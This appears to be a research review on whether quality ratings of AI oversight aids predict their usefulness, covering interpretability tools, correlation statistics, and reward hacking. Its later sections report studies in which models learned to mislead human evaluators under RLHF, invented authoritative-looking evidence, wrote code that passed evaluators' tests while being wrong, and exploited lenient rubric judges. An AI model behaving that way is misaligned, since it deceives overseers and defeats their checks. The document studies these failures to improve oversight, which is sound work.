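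An NLA can score well even when its statements are implausible. Before the main training, the two models train on plausible guesses that Claude wrote about what the activations might represent. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version that trained on implausible statements at this stage instead. That version reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

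*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two things an overseer might want from a description of an activation. *Identification* means telling which activation it describes, and *discrimination* means telling whether the description is true or false. The experiment used a public natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's second model turned each candidate description into an activation, and the experiment selected the description whose activation was closer to the real one.

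| Original description compared with | Original wins |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of activations from other conversations | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2% of comparisons (chance is 50%) |

The second figure comes from only 35 conversations, and its confidence interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance. The angles between the activations explain the difference. Replacing a description with one from another conversation increased the reconstruction error by about 24 degrees, but making one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", increased it by only 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did.

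This was a favourable test for the NLA, since the second model had trained with the first and the comparison used the real activation, which no human overseer could see. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. All the false claims were about the conversation, so a person could have checked them by reading it. Nobody can run the same test on claims about what a model intends, which overseers most need to verify, because nobody knows which of those claims are true.

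NLAs can still be useful. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI investigators to find the cause of a planted fault, those with an NLA succeeded more often than those without. However, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that long training can reduce performance on some auditing tasks. An investigator can get a valuable lead from a description that is wrong in its details, as long as it checks the lead another way.

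### Predicting how a model will behave

It is less clear whether these tools help with faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to mostly real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names were evidently causing the mistake.

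Each edit provides a question with a known answer, which is whether it would change the behaviour. The researchers counted the answer as yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it changed it by at most 15. They left out cases in between. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the answer from the original conversation, either alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools:

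- a sparse autoencoder
- an NLA
- an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models the researchers studied. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The tools affected the answers, but the cases where they misled the predictor or left out what it needed offset the cases where they helped.

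The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it almost never connected them. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. The output would have scored highly on a rubric for covering the relevant topics, even though it rarely included the connection the predictor needed.

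The same types of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training leaves unusual traces in a model's activations. If a model has a hidden bias towards a word, for instance, the word may appear in its activations even when nothing in the conversation has mentioned it. The cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which anyone can already see. Success at finding planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well a tool explains natural ones.

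There may also have been little left for the tools to add, because some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without trying it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models on many such questions about their own behaviour, and the trained models predicted about as well as Opus did from the conversation alone. Anyone who can run the model could make the edit and look at the result, but the researchers treat the prediction test as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

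They also re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may have saved time, but these cases don't show that it was necessary.

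Whether an explanation helps can depend on how capable its reader is. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text, and asked other models to predict that behaviour using the explanations. Weaker readers predicted better with the explanations, but stronger readers predicted worse because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A single quality rating therefore can't be right for both groups, and an aid that helps one overseer may mislead a more capable replacement.

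## What a correlation across a handful of methods can show

Suppose a developer tests a few aids and finds that those with higher average ratings also help overseers more. Each method (an aid, or a version of one) supplies a single data point to this correlation, and studies rarely have many. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used six common datasets for checking automatic metrics against human scores, and these contained between 5 and 16 systems each. A strong correlation across so few methods may justify rejecting an aid with terrible ratings, but it usually doesn't justify replacing performance tests with ratings when choosing between two good aids.

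### How uncertain the correlation is

The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation r across n methods starts by converting r to another scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The 95% confidence limits for a correlation on the Fisher z scale are z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of methods. For r = 0.9 and five methods, z is 1.47 and the margin is 1.39, so the limits are 0.09 and 2.86. Converted back to correlations, they are 0.09 and 0.99.

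| Number of methods | Interval if r = 0.5 | Interval if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 113 | 0.35 to 0.63 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

A correlation of 0.9 observed across five methods is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. If ratings and usefulness both follow bell curves across methods, a true correlation of 0.9 means that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen methods is the more useful one 86% of the time. That figure falls to 53%, barely better than chance, if the true correlation is 0.09, and rises to about 96% if it is 0.99.

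Rankings of a few methods can also agree by chance. Four methods can come in 24 different orders, so ratings that have nothing to do with usefulness will still put four methods in order of usefulness one time in 24, and three methods one time in six.

Ratings can even more easily put the best method first by luck. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support for people answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and also got the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. That is encouraging, but ratings unrelated to accuracy would still put the best of four methods first a quarter of the time. The three ratings also don't count as three separate confirmations, because they came from the same people, and someone who likes an explanation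 tends to rate it higher on everything.

### One very bad method can create a correlation

In this invented example, the first four aids have similar ratings and similar results, and the fifth is much worse on both.

| Aid | Average rating | Overseers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 71% |
| Q | 4.1 | 69% |
| R | 4.2 | 72% |
| S | 4.3 | 70% |
| T | 2.0 | 55% |

Across the first four, the correlation is exactly 0. Adding T raises it to 0.98. The ratings correctly identify T as a bad aid but don't help in choosing among the other four, which is probably the decision the developer faces. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this problem and runs from 0.73 to almost 1, because the formula assumes that no method lies so far from the rest.

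*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports the same effect in data from a 2019 translation competition. Researchers there judge automatic metrics by how well they correlate with human scores across the competing systems. The metric BLEU, which counts the phrases a translation shares with a human one, had a correlation of 0.85 for English-to-Kazakh translation, and 0.58 without two outlying systems.

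The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original sentence. Like most ratings of oversight aids, it uses no reference text. Its correlation was 0.92 across 22 English-to-German systems and fell to −0.01 after Mathur and colleagues removed the two outliers.

Outliers can also make a real link look weaker. One poor Gujarati-to-English system scored too high on most metrics, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. A developer should therefore report the correlation both with and without outliers.

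To avoid choosing outliers by eye, Mathur and colleagues calculate how far each system's human score is from the median, then divide by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They treat a system as an outlier if the result is above 2.5. For aid T, the result is 15 / 1.483 = 10.1, while no other aid exceeds 1.4. The rule uses only the human scores (here, the overseers' accuracy). A method with a high rating and poor results belongs in the analysis, even if it looks out of place on a plot, because it is evidence of an error in the ratings.

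Correlations across small sets of methods are unstable even without outliers. Among the German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two sets share three systems.

### Choosing between similar methods

Developers mostly compare a new version of an aid with a slightly older one, so they need to know how well ratings separate methods of similar quality. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied this with two sets of summarization systems. They kept only the pairs whose metric scores differed slightly, then used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the metric and human raters about which system was better.

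| Metric and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, 16 systems | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1, the same 16 systems | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, 25 other systems | 0.73 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Two systems are "close" on this metric if their scores differ by up to half a point, about the average improvement that researchers were reporting. If no scores tie, a tau of 0.73 means that the metric picks the better system in 86% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means that it does so in 50%. Most of ROUGE-1's apparent success came from pairs of systems that were easy to tell apart.

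Deutsch and colleagues warn that few pairs were this close and that there may have been too few human judgements to rank similar systems correctly. Errors in the human scores could therefore explain some of the disagreement. It is uncertain whether the metrics fail on close pairs, but this uncertainty is not a reason to assume they succeed.

Ratings of AI agents show a similar pattern. *scBench-Long* (2026) compared the rubric scores of agents analysing data from single cells with whether each agent reached the right conclusion. The rubric scores broadly separated strong models from weak ones. But when Claude Opus 4.8 ran in two different software set-ups, the one with the slightly higher rubric score had the lower success rate.

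Larger improvements in ratings can mislead too. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) tested four methods of selecting artificial training examples for African languages against a simple baseline. All four selected better-rated examples than the baseline did, but three of them produced training sets that led to worse models.

### Opposite links within and between methods

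Quality ratings and measured usefulness can correlate in one direction across methods and in the opposite direction within every method. In this invented example, each aid's explanations are split into a lower-rated half and a higher-rated half.

| | Lower-rated half: rating, accuracy | Higher-rated half: rating, accuracy | Average: rating, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid X | 2.5, 68% | 3.5, 62% | 3.0, 65% |
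| Aid Y | 3.0, 73% | 4.0, 67% | 3.5, 70% |
| Aid Z | 3.5, 78% | 4.5, 72% | 4.0, 75% |

The correlation across the three averages is 1, but within each aid, overseers are six points less accurate with the higher-rated explanations. This could happen if each aid writes longer and more impressive explanations for the hardest cases. A developer could use these ratings to choose aid Z, but anyone who used them to decide which of Z's explanations needed a second check would choose the lower-rated half, where overseers are more accurate.

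If the developer calculated one correlation across all six halves, ignoring which aid each came from, it would be 0.05. The developer could therefore draw three different conclusions from the same data. Using real data, Gao and colleagues found that the way researchers group scores changes which automatic metrics appear best, and that some researchers don't clearly report which grouping they used.

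*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a milder difference between comparisons across conditions and comparisons across individuals. Average ratings tended to be higher in conditions where explanations described the AI more correctly. But a person's ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.24 at most, with how well that person could predict the AI's behaviour. The five rating questions correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, so they seem to have measured a general impression.

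### Length and other common causes

Ratings and usefulness can also rise together because both depend on something else. If length correlates at 0.8 with ratings and at 0.8 with accuracy, and nothing else connects the two, ratings and accuracy will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Ratings would still predict accuracy among the existing aids, but they would fail for a new aid that was short and useful, or long and useless.

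Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, developed an easy-to-compute score for a model's written reasoning. They give a weak model the beginning of a correct chain of reasoning and see whether it can finish the problem. The score, which they call "transfer utility", is the average result over beginnings of different lengths. Computing it doesn't involve checking anybody's work, so they also tested whether models with higher scores were easier for AI to monitor.

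In these tests, small models acted as monitors and judged whether reasoning by 11 larger models was correct. Some mistakes occurred naturally, and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted others. The table shows the results for one monitor, Phi-3-mini. The outcome is its F1 score, which falls with both missed mistakes and false alarms.

| Problems | Mistakes | Correlation with F1 | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
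| Mathematics | Planted | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Natural | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT | Planted | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Natural | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Graduate science | Planted | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Graduate science | Natural | −0.71 | −0.44 |

The score, the monitor and the 11 models are the same in every row, yet the correlation ranges from 0.85 to −0.71. For planted mistakes in science, the score also correlated at 0.77 with the share of warnings that were right. That correlation fell to −0.09 after the researchers adjusted for length.

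Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small monitors lack the knowledge to check graduate science. This is plausible, since Phi-3-mini was barely better than chance on those problems. It caught none of the natural mistakes by Kimi-K2, the model with the highest transfer utility. The correlation after adjusting for length is −0.09, but with 11 models the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.6, so a substantial link is still possible.

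The mathematics results are the best evidence for the score, and the published figures for each model allow a check of how well it ranks close competitors. The model with the higher score was easier to monitor in 47 of all 55 pairs with planted mistakes and 46 with natural ones. Among the six highest-scoring models, this was true in 13 of 15 pairs with planted mistakes but only 8 of 15 with natural ones. So for natural mistakes, the score separated good models from bad ones but was almost no help in choosing among the good ones.

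### Noise and selective reporting

A weak correlation doesn't prove that ratings are useless, because random error in either measure hides a true link. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is roughly

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of accuracy),

where reliability is the share of the variation between methods that is real. Suppose that aids differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of three points, and the researchers collect 200 judgements for each. The random error is then also about three points, so only about half of the variation is real. Even if the ratings contain no noise and the true correlation is 0.9, the observed one will be around 0.63. With 2,000 judgements per aid, it will be around 0.86.

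Average ratings also need enough data to be reliable. In the spatial biology study, Diks and colleagues found that rubric scores varied more between repeated attempts by the same model at the same task (a standard deviation of 8.7 points) than between judges who marked the same attempt (5.3 points). Adding attempts therefore improves the average's reliability more than adding judges does.

Quality ratings and measured usefulness can correlate because they share noise. When researchers test each aid on different cases, an aid that happens to get easy cases may have both better ratings and better results. They can avoid this by using the same cases for every aid.

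Researchers can also create false correlations by choosing rubrics or methods after seeing the results. A rubric unrelated to usefulness has a 4% chance of ranking four methods perfectly, but if researchers try ten independent ones, there is a 35% chance that at least one will. If six methods have ratings unrelated to their usefulness, there is a 29% chance that researchers can get a perfect ranking of four by dropping two. Researchers should state their exclusion rules in advance, because they can usually find a reason to drop two methods, such as a bug or an unusual format.

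### Why more ratings don't add methods

Rating ten thousand explanations from each of five aids makes the five average ratings very precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only five data points, so its confidence interval is as wide as it would be with fewer ratings.

Researchers had usually calculated a system's metric score from the 100 summaries that people had also judged. Deutsch and colleagues instead scored the system's summaries of all 11,490 articles in the test set, which removed about 99% of the random variation in the metric scores. The confidence intervals for the correlations became 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on the other. The remaining uncertainty came largely from the human judgements, which are harder to collect.

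Those intervals also apply only to the systems tested, because the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of articles but kept the same systems. A developer who wants to use ratings to judge a new aid needs to know how much the correlation would change with different systems.

### A better analysis

A team with average ratings and measured results for several methods should go through these steps in order:

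1. Plot each method as a labelled point, with its rating on one axis and its usefulness on the other. A plot makes an outlier like aid T obvious.
2. Leave out each method in turn and recalculate the correlation. For the five aids above, it stays at 0.98 or 0.99 whenever P, Q, R or S is missing and falls to 0 without T.
3. Count how often the higher-rated method is the more useful one among close competitors, using the size of gap that the team expects between real versions.
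4. Calculate the interval by resampling methods as well as cases.
5. Fit a multilevel model, which separates the link between methods from the link within them.
6. Test the ratings on methods that nobody used when writing or adjusting the rubric.

The second step can change how much weight a result deserves. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) measured how a type of training affected various models and correlated those effects with existing measures such as model size. In one of its three test environments, leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation with size to 0.12. The researchers traced this to one large model, LLaMA-13B, and reported that the result was sensitive to which models they included.

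*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) describes a suitable procedure for the fourth step. A program randomly draws as many methods as there are in the study, allowing repeats, does the same with the cases, and calculates the correlation for that sample. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With five methods, about a third of the samples will leave out any particular one, so the interval will show whether the result depends on that method. But resampling can't make up for having too few methods, and with only four or five the interval itself is rough.

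The multilevel model in the fifth step can take this form:

logit P(correct) = b₀ + b₁ × (aid's average rating) + b₂ × (this explanation's rating − aid's average rating) + aid effect + case effect + overseer effect.

The logit converts a probability to a scale without limits. A positive b₁ means overseers do better with higher-rated aids, and a positive b₂ means they do better with an aid's higher-rated explanations. For aids X, Y and Z, b₁ would be positive and b₂ negative. The three effects allow for aids that are unusually helpful for their rating, unusually hard cases, and unusually good overseers. Without the aid effect, the model would treat thousands of judgements as independent evidence about b₁ and produce a much too narrow interval.

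The last step matters because a link found in one setting may not hold in another. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) studied debates in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, so the paper proposed using ratings of persuasiveness, based on how often each debater wins, to improve oversight when the correct answers aren't known. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested a wider set of tasks and again found that stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy, but the effect was small. It was clearer when the judge had to rely on the debaters for information from a text than on questions without such a text.

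### Re-examining a correlation of 0.95

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually strong link between a quality rating and a practical result. The researchers studied reward models, which oversee another model's training by judging its answers. These reward models compare two answers, write their reasons and give a verdict. Developers normally check only how often the verdict is right ("label accuracy"). The researchers added a "fidelity score", the share of comparisons in which the verdict is right and an LLM judge also finds that the reasons match a reference explanation.

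They then used seven reward models to train copies of Qwen3-8B and averaged each copy's results on eight benchmarks. They scored the reward models on a set of comparisons called HelpSteer3. Across the seven, fidelity had a correlation of 0.947 with the benchmark averages, and label accuracy had a correlation of 0.366. They conclude that fidelity predicts the benchmark results much better than label accuracy does.

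| Reward model | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Trained copy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

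The paper's results table has no average for RRM-32B, but the two published correlations imply a value of about 54.8. On a plot, RRM-32B would be far below the other models because the copy trained with it got much worse during training.

Without RRM-32B, the correlation for fidelity falls only slightly, to 0.90, but the correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81, so most of the difference between the two measures came from one reward model. With scores from the paper's other two sets of comparisons, leaving out RRM-32B also raises the correlation for label accuracy, from 0.38 to 0.66 and from 0.22 to 0.65. Fidelity still has the higher correlation in all three sets, but with six reward models the intervals are wide, from 0.31 to 0.99 for the 0.90 and from 0 to 0.98 for the 0.81. Leaving out the best reward model as well reduces the correlation for fidelity to 0.67.

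Fidelity was no better than label accuracy for choosing between pairs of the six reward models. The reward model with the higher fidelity score trained the better copy in 12 of 15 pairs. Label accuracy was also right in 12, wrong in 2 and tied in 1. The three exceptions for fidelity were all among the six closest pairs, so it did no better than chance there. Some of the trained copies differ by less than a point, so repeating the training might change their order.

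The seven reward models are not independent either. Six are versions of Qwen3, the same family as the model they trained, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that sharing a lineage with the trained model affects how well a reward model works in this kind of training. Lai and colleagues also developed the fidelity score after noticing that RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar label accuracy but very different results, so these two are not a fair test of the score. With those two removed, the correlation is still 0.90, but the interval for the remaining five starts at 0.08.

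Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence than the overall correlation. Training on reasons as well as verdicts gave a fidelity score 7.4 points higher than training on verdicts alone for the smaller model, and 13.9 points higher for the larger one. The copies these models trained improved by 2.1 and 2.3 points, while label accuracy rose by less than one point. Smaller changes in fidelity were misleading. Training on verdicts alone raised the smaller model's fidelity by 0.9 points but worsened the result of using it, and lowered the larger model's fidelity by 4.4 points but improved the result.

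A developer could reasonably take a very low fidelity score as a warning and a gain of ten points as a promising sign. To justify skipping the training runs, researchers would need to score a dozen or more unrelated reward models, predict which would train the better copies, then train with all of them to check the predictions.

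## What happens when aids are selected or trained on their ratings

Developers measure the correlation between ratings and usefulness on existing aids, but they want to use it to get better ones, either by picking the highest-rated aid or by training a model to write explanations that score well. Picking usually delivers part of the benefit that the correlation predicts, but training can destroy the correlation because it produces aids unlike any that the developers tested.

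### Choosing the top-rated aid

Suppose that ratings and usefulness follow a joint normal distribution across aids, with correlation ρ. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, the best prediction of an aid's usefulness is ρ times its rating. The highest rating among 16 randomly drawn aids is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected usefulness of the top-rated aid = ρ × 1.77.

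If ratings tracked usefulness perfectly, choosing the top-rated aid would gain 1.77 standard deviations of usefulness over the average aid. If ratings correlate with usefulness at ρ = 0.5, the gain is half that, 0.88, and about one time in six the top-rated aid is less useful than the average aid.

The table applies this to 16 aids whose true accuracy has a standard deviation of three points, as in the previous section's example. It assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that overseers are right about 75% of the time.

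| Method | Average gain over a randomly chosen aid |
|---|---|
| Pick the top-rated aid and measure nothing | 2.6 points |
| Measure all 16 aids, with 200 judgements each | 3.7 points |
| Measure only the four top-rated aids, with 800 judgements each | 4.2 points |
| Know every aid's true accuracy | 5.3 points |

Both methods that involve measurement take 3,200 judgements. Shortlisting by rating does slightly better because developers can measure the remaining aids more precisely. If the ratings were worthless, shortlisting would gain only about 2.8 points, so a team that shortlists risks losing about one point to gain half a point.

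With 1,000 candidates, the top rating averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula predicts a gain of 1.62. But this assumes the link between ratings and usefulness stays equally strong at extreme ratings, where developers have few or no measurements. An explanation can get an extreme rating because it is excellent, or because it has a lot of something that raters overvalue.

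The right value of ρ also depends on what developers are choosing between. To pick the best of several explanations of the same case, they need ratings that predict which of those explanations are more useful, and a correlation across different cases doesn't show that the ratings do this.

### Why training goes further than selection

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the model may write answers it would almost never have written at the start. *Reward hacking* means raising the score while what it is supposed to measure stays the same or gets worse.

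For example, explanations that cite statistics might at first be more useful than others, because the model cites statistics only when it has found good evidence. Ratings from people who like statistics would then predict usefulness. But a model trained on those ratings can learn to put a statistic in every explanation and invent one where it has none. Its ratings would rise, but they would no longer predict usefulness.

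In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts to study how models find them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a judge's score plus a bonus for something irrelevant, such as particular words, a blessing or praise of its own answer. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training.

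The model tended to exploit a shortcut sooner if the planted feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it is worrying for validation. A feature that accompanies good work makes ratings look more accurate when developers check them, and it may also be the first thing the model exploits in training.

The damage can be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored 42.8 before training. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, but 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

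A team can cause the same problem without reinforcement learning if it repeatedly rates versions of a prompt, keeps the top-rated one and rewrites it. The team is then training the aid on the ratings by hand.

### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's judgement changes when a model is trained on their approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually rewards a model with a score that approximates people's ratings.

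In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Its reward was designed to match either people's judgements of similar arguments or votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed two very simple tests, because human evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

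The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The last row of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Change from before to after training | Answers, Chatbot Arena reward | Answers, argument-rating reward | Programs |
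|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people approved | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the argument-rating reward, people did worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes for answers both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

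The original and trained question-answering models both invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model's looked authoritative. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

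People's verdicts on the programs correlated at 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, almost the same as the ρ in the selection example, so picking programs by those verdicts should have brought a real improvement. Training on an imitation of the verdicts, however, made programs more convincing but hardly more correct.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correct answers. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. But the models' arguments did not improve. They were generally unconvincing and often left people unsure. Rewarding correctness therefore avoided most of the harm but did not produce a good oversight aid.

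The experiment shows that training on approval can make an explanation much more misleading, even when nobody intends it. It doesn't show whether the trained arguments were worse than no argument, because no evaluator judged the answers without one. The models were also small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under time pressure.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Rubrics might seem harder to exploit than general approval, because each criterion states what an answer needs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A language model marked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the reward was the share of the rubric's points the answer earned. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same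 answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the marks had to come from the judges.

At regular intervals, the researchers calculated how often all three stronger judges refused credit for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three refused 39% of new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

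A check before training would have made the weaker judge look much safer than it was, because training shifted the model toward answers that this judge graded wrongly. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weaker judge agreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 82.9% of criteria, compared with 92.1% for the better judge.

Both judges made the same three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what was required, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. If a rubric for oversight aids requires an explanation to name the most doubtful step and say why it is doubtful, a model could learn to name a step and leave out the reason.

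### Rubrics with missing criteria

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues used the better judge to train a model on medical questions, then compared it with the original model. The three strong models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

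The judges without rubrics also scored five qualities from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether claims were true or that penalized unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second kind fell slightly. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers did not test whether different weights would have prevented this, so the explanation is unproven.

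No people took part, and the judges without rubrics could be wrong too. The trained model's score on HealthBench kept rising to the end of training, so it also did better by physicians' rubrics. But most of the weight in those rubrics was also on what an answer should contain. To find out which verdict to trust, researchers would have to test whether people make better decisions with one model's answers than with the other's.

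A checklist of facts or bugs that a summary or critique should mention has the same weakness. It works well for scoring aids that weren't trained on it, but using it as a training reward would encourage long aids that mention everything and make the important line hard to find.

### Remedies for rubric hacking

Several remedies make a rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut earns a reward every time. They grade all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair.

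They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models' answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows Sonnet's scores for that model.

| | Medical, best checkpoint | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
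|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropout | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Ending training at the right time would have helped more. On science questions, the best checkpoint without dropout scored ten points higher than the late-training average with dropout. But developers can find that checkpoint only by using the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

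Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion can still reward the same shortcut. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers was also slightly worse than dropping none, possibly because the model was learning to exploit them.

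Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that a chat model's conciseness score steadily fell while its total score rose, because other qualities had more criteria and more weight. Their remedy sorts the criteria into broad qualities, compares a model's answers on each quality separately, and weights the qualities equally. They compared this method with dropout on Qwen3-4B, averaging the trained models' scores over training steps 400 to 600.

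| | Chat | Research questions | Science exam | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal weight for each quality | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Equal weighting helped most where the original weights were most uneven. On medical questions, where the weights were more balanced, it did about as well as dropout. Equal weighting can't restore a quality that has no criterion. To account for such qualities, Xia and colleagues add a general preference score, after removing the part that the rubric already explains.

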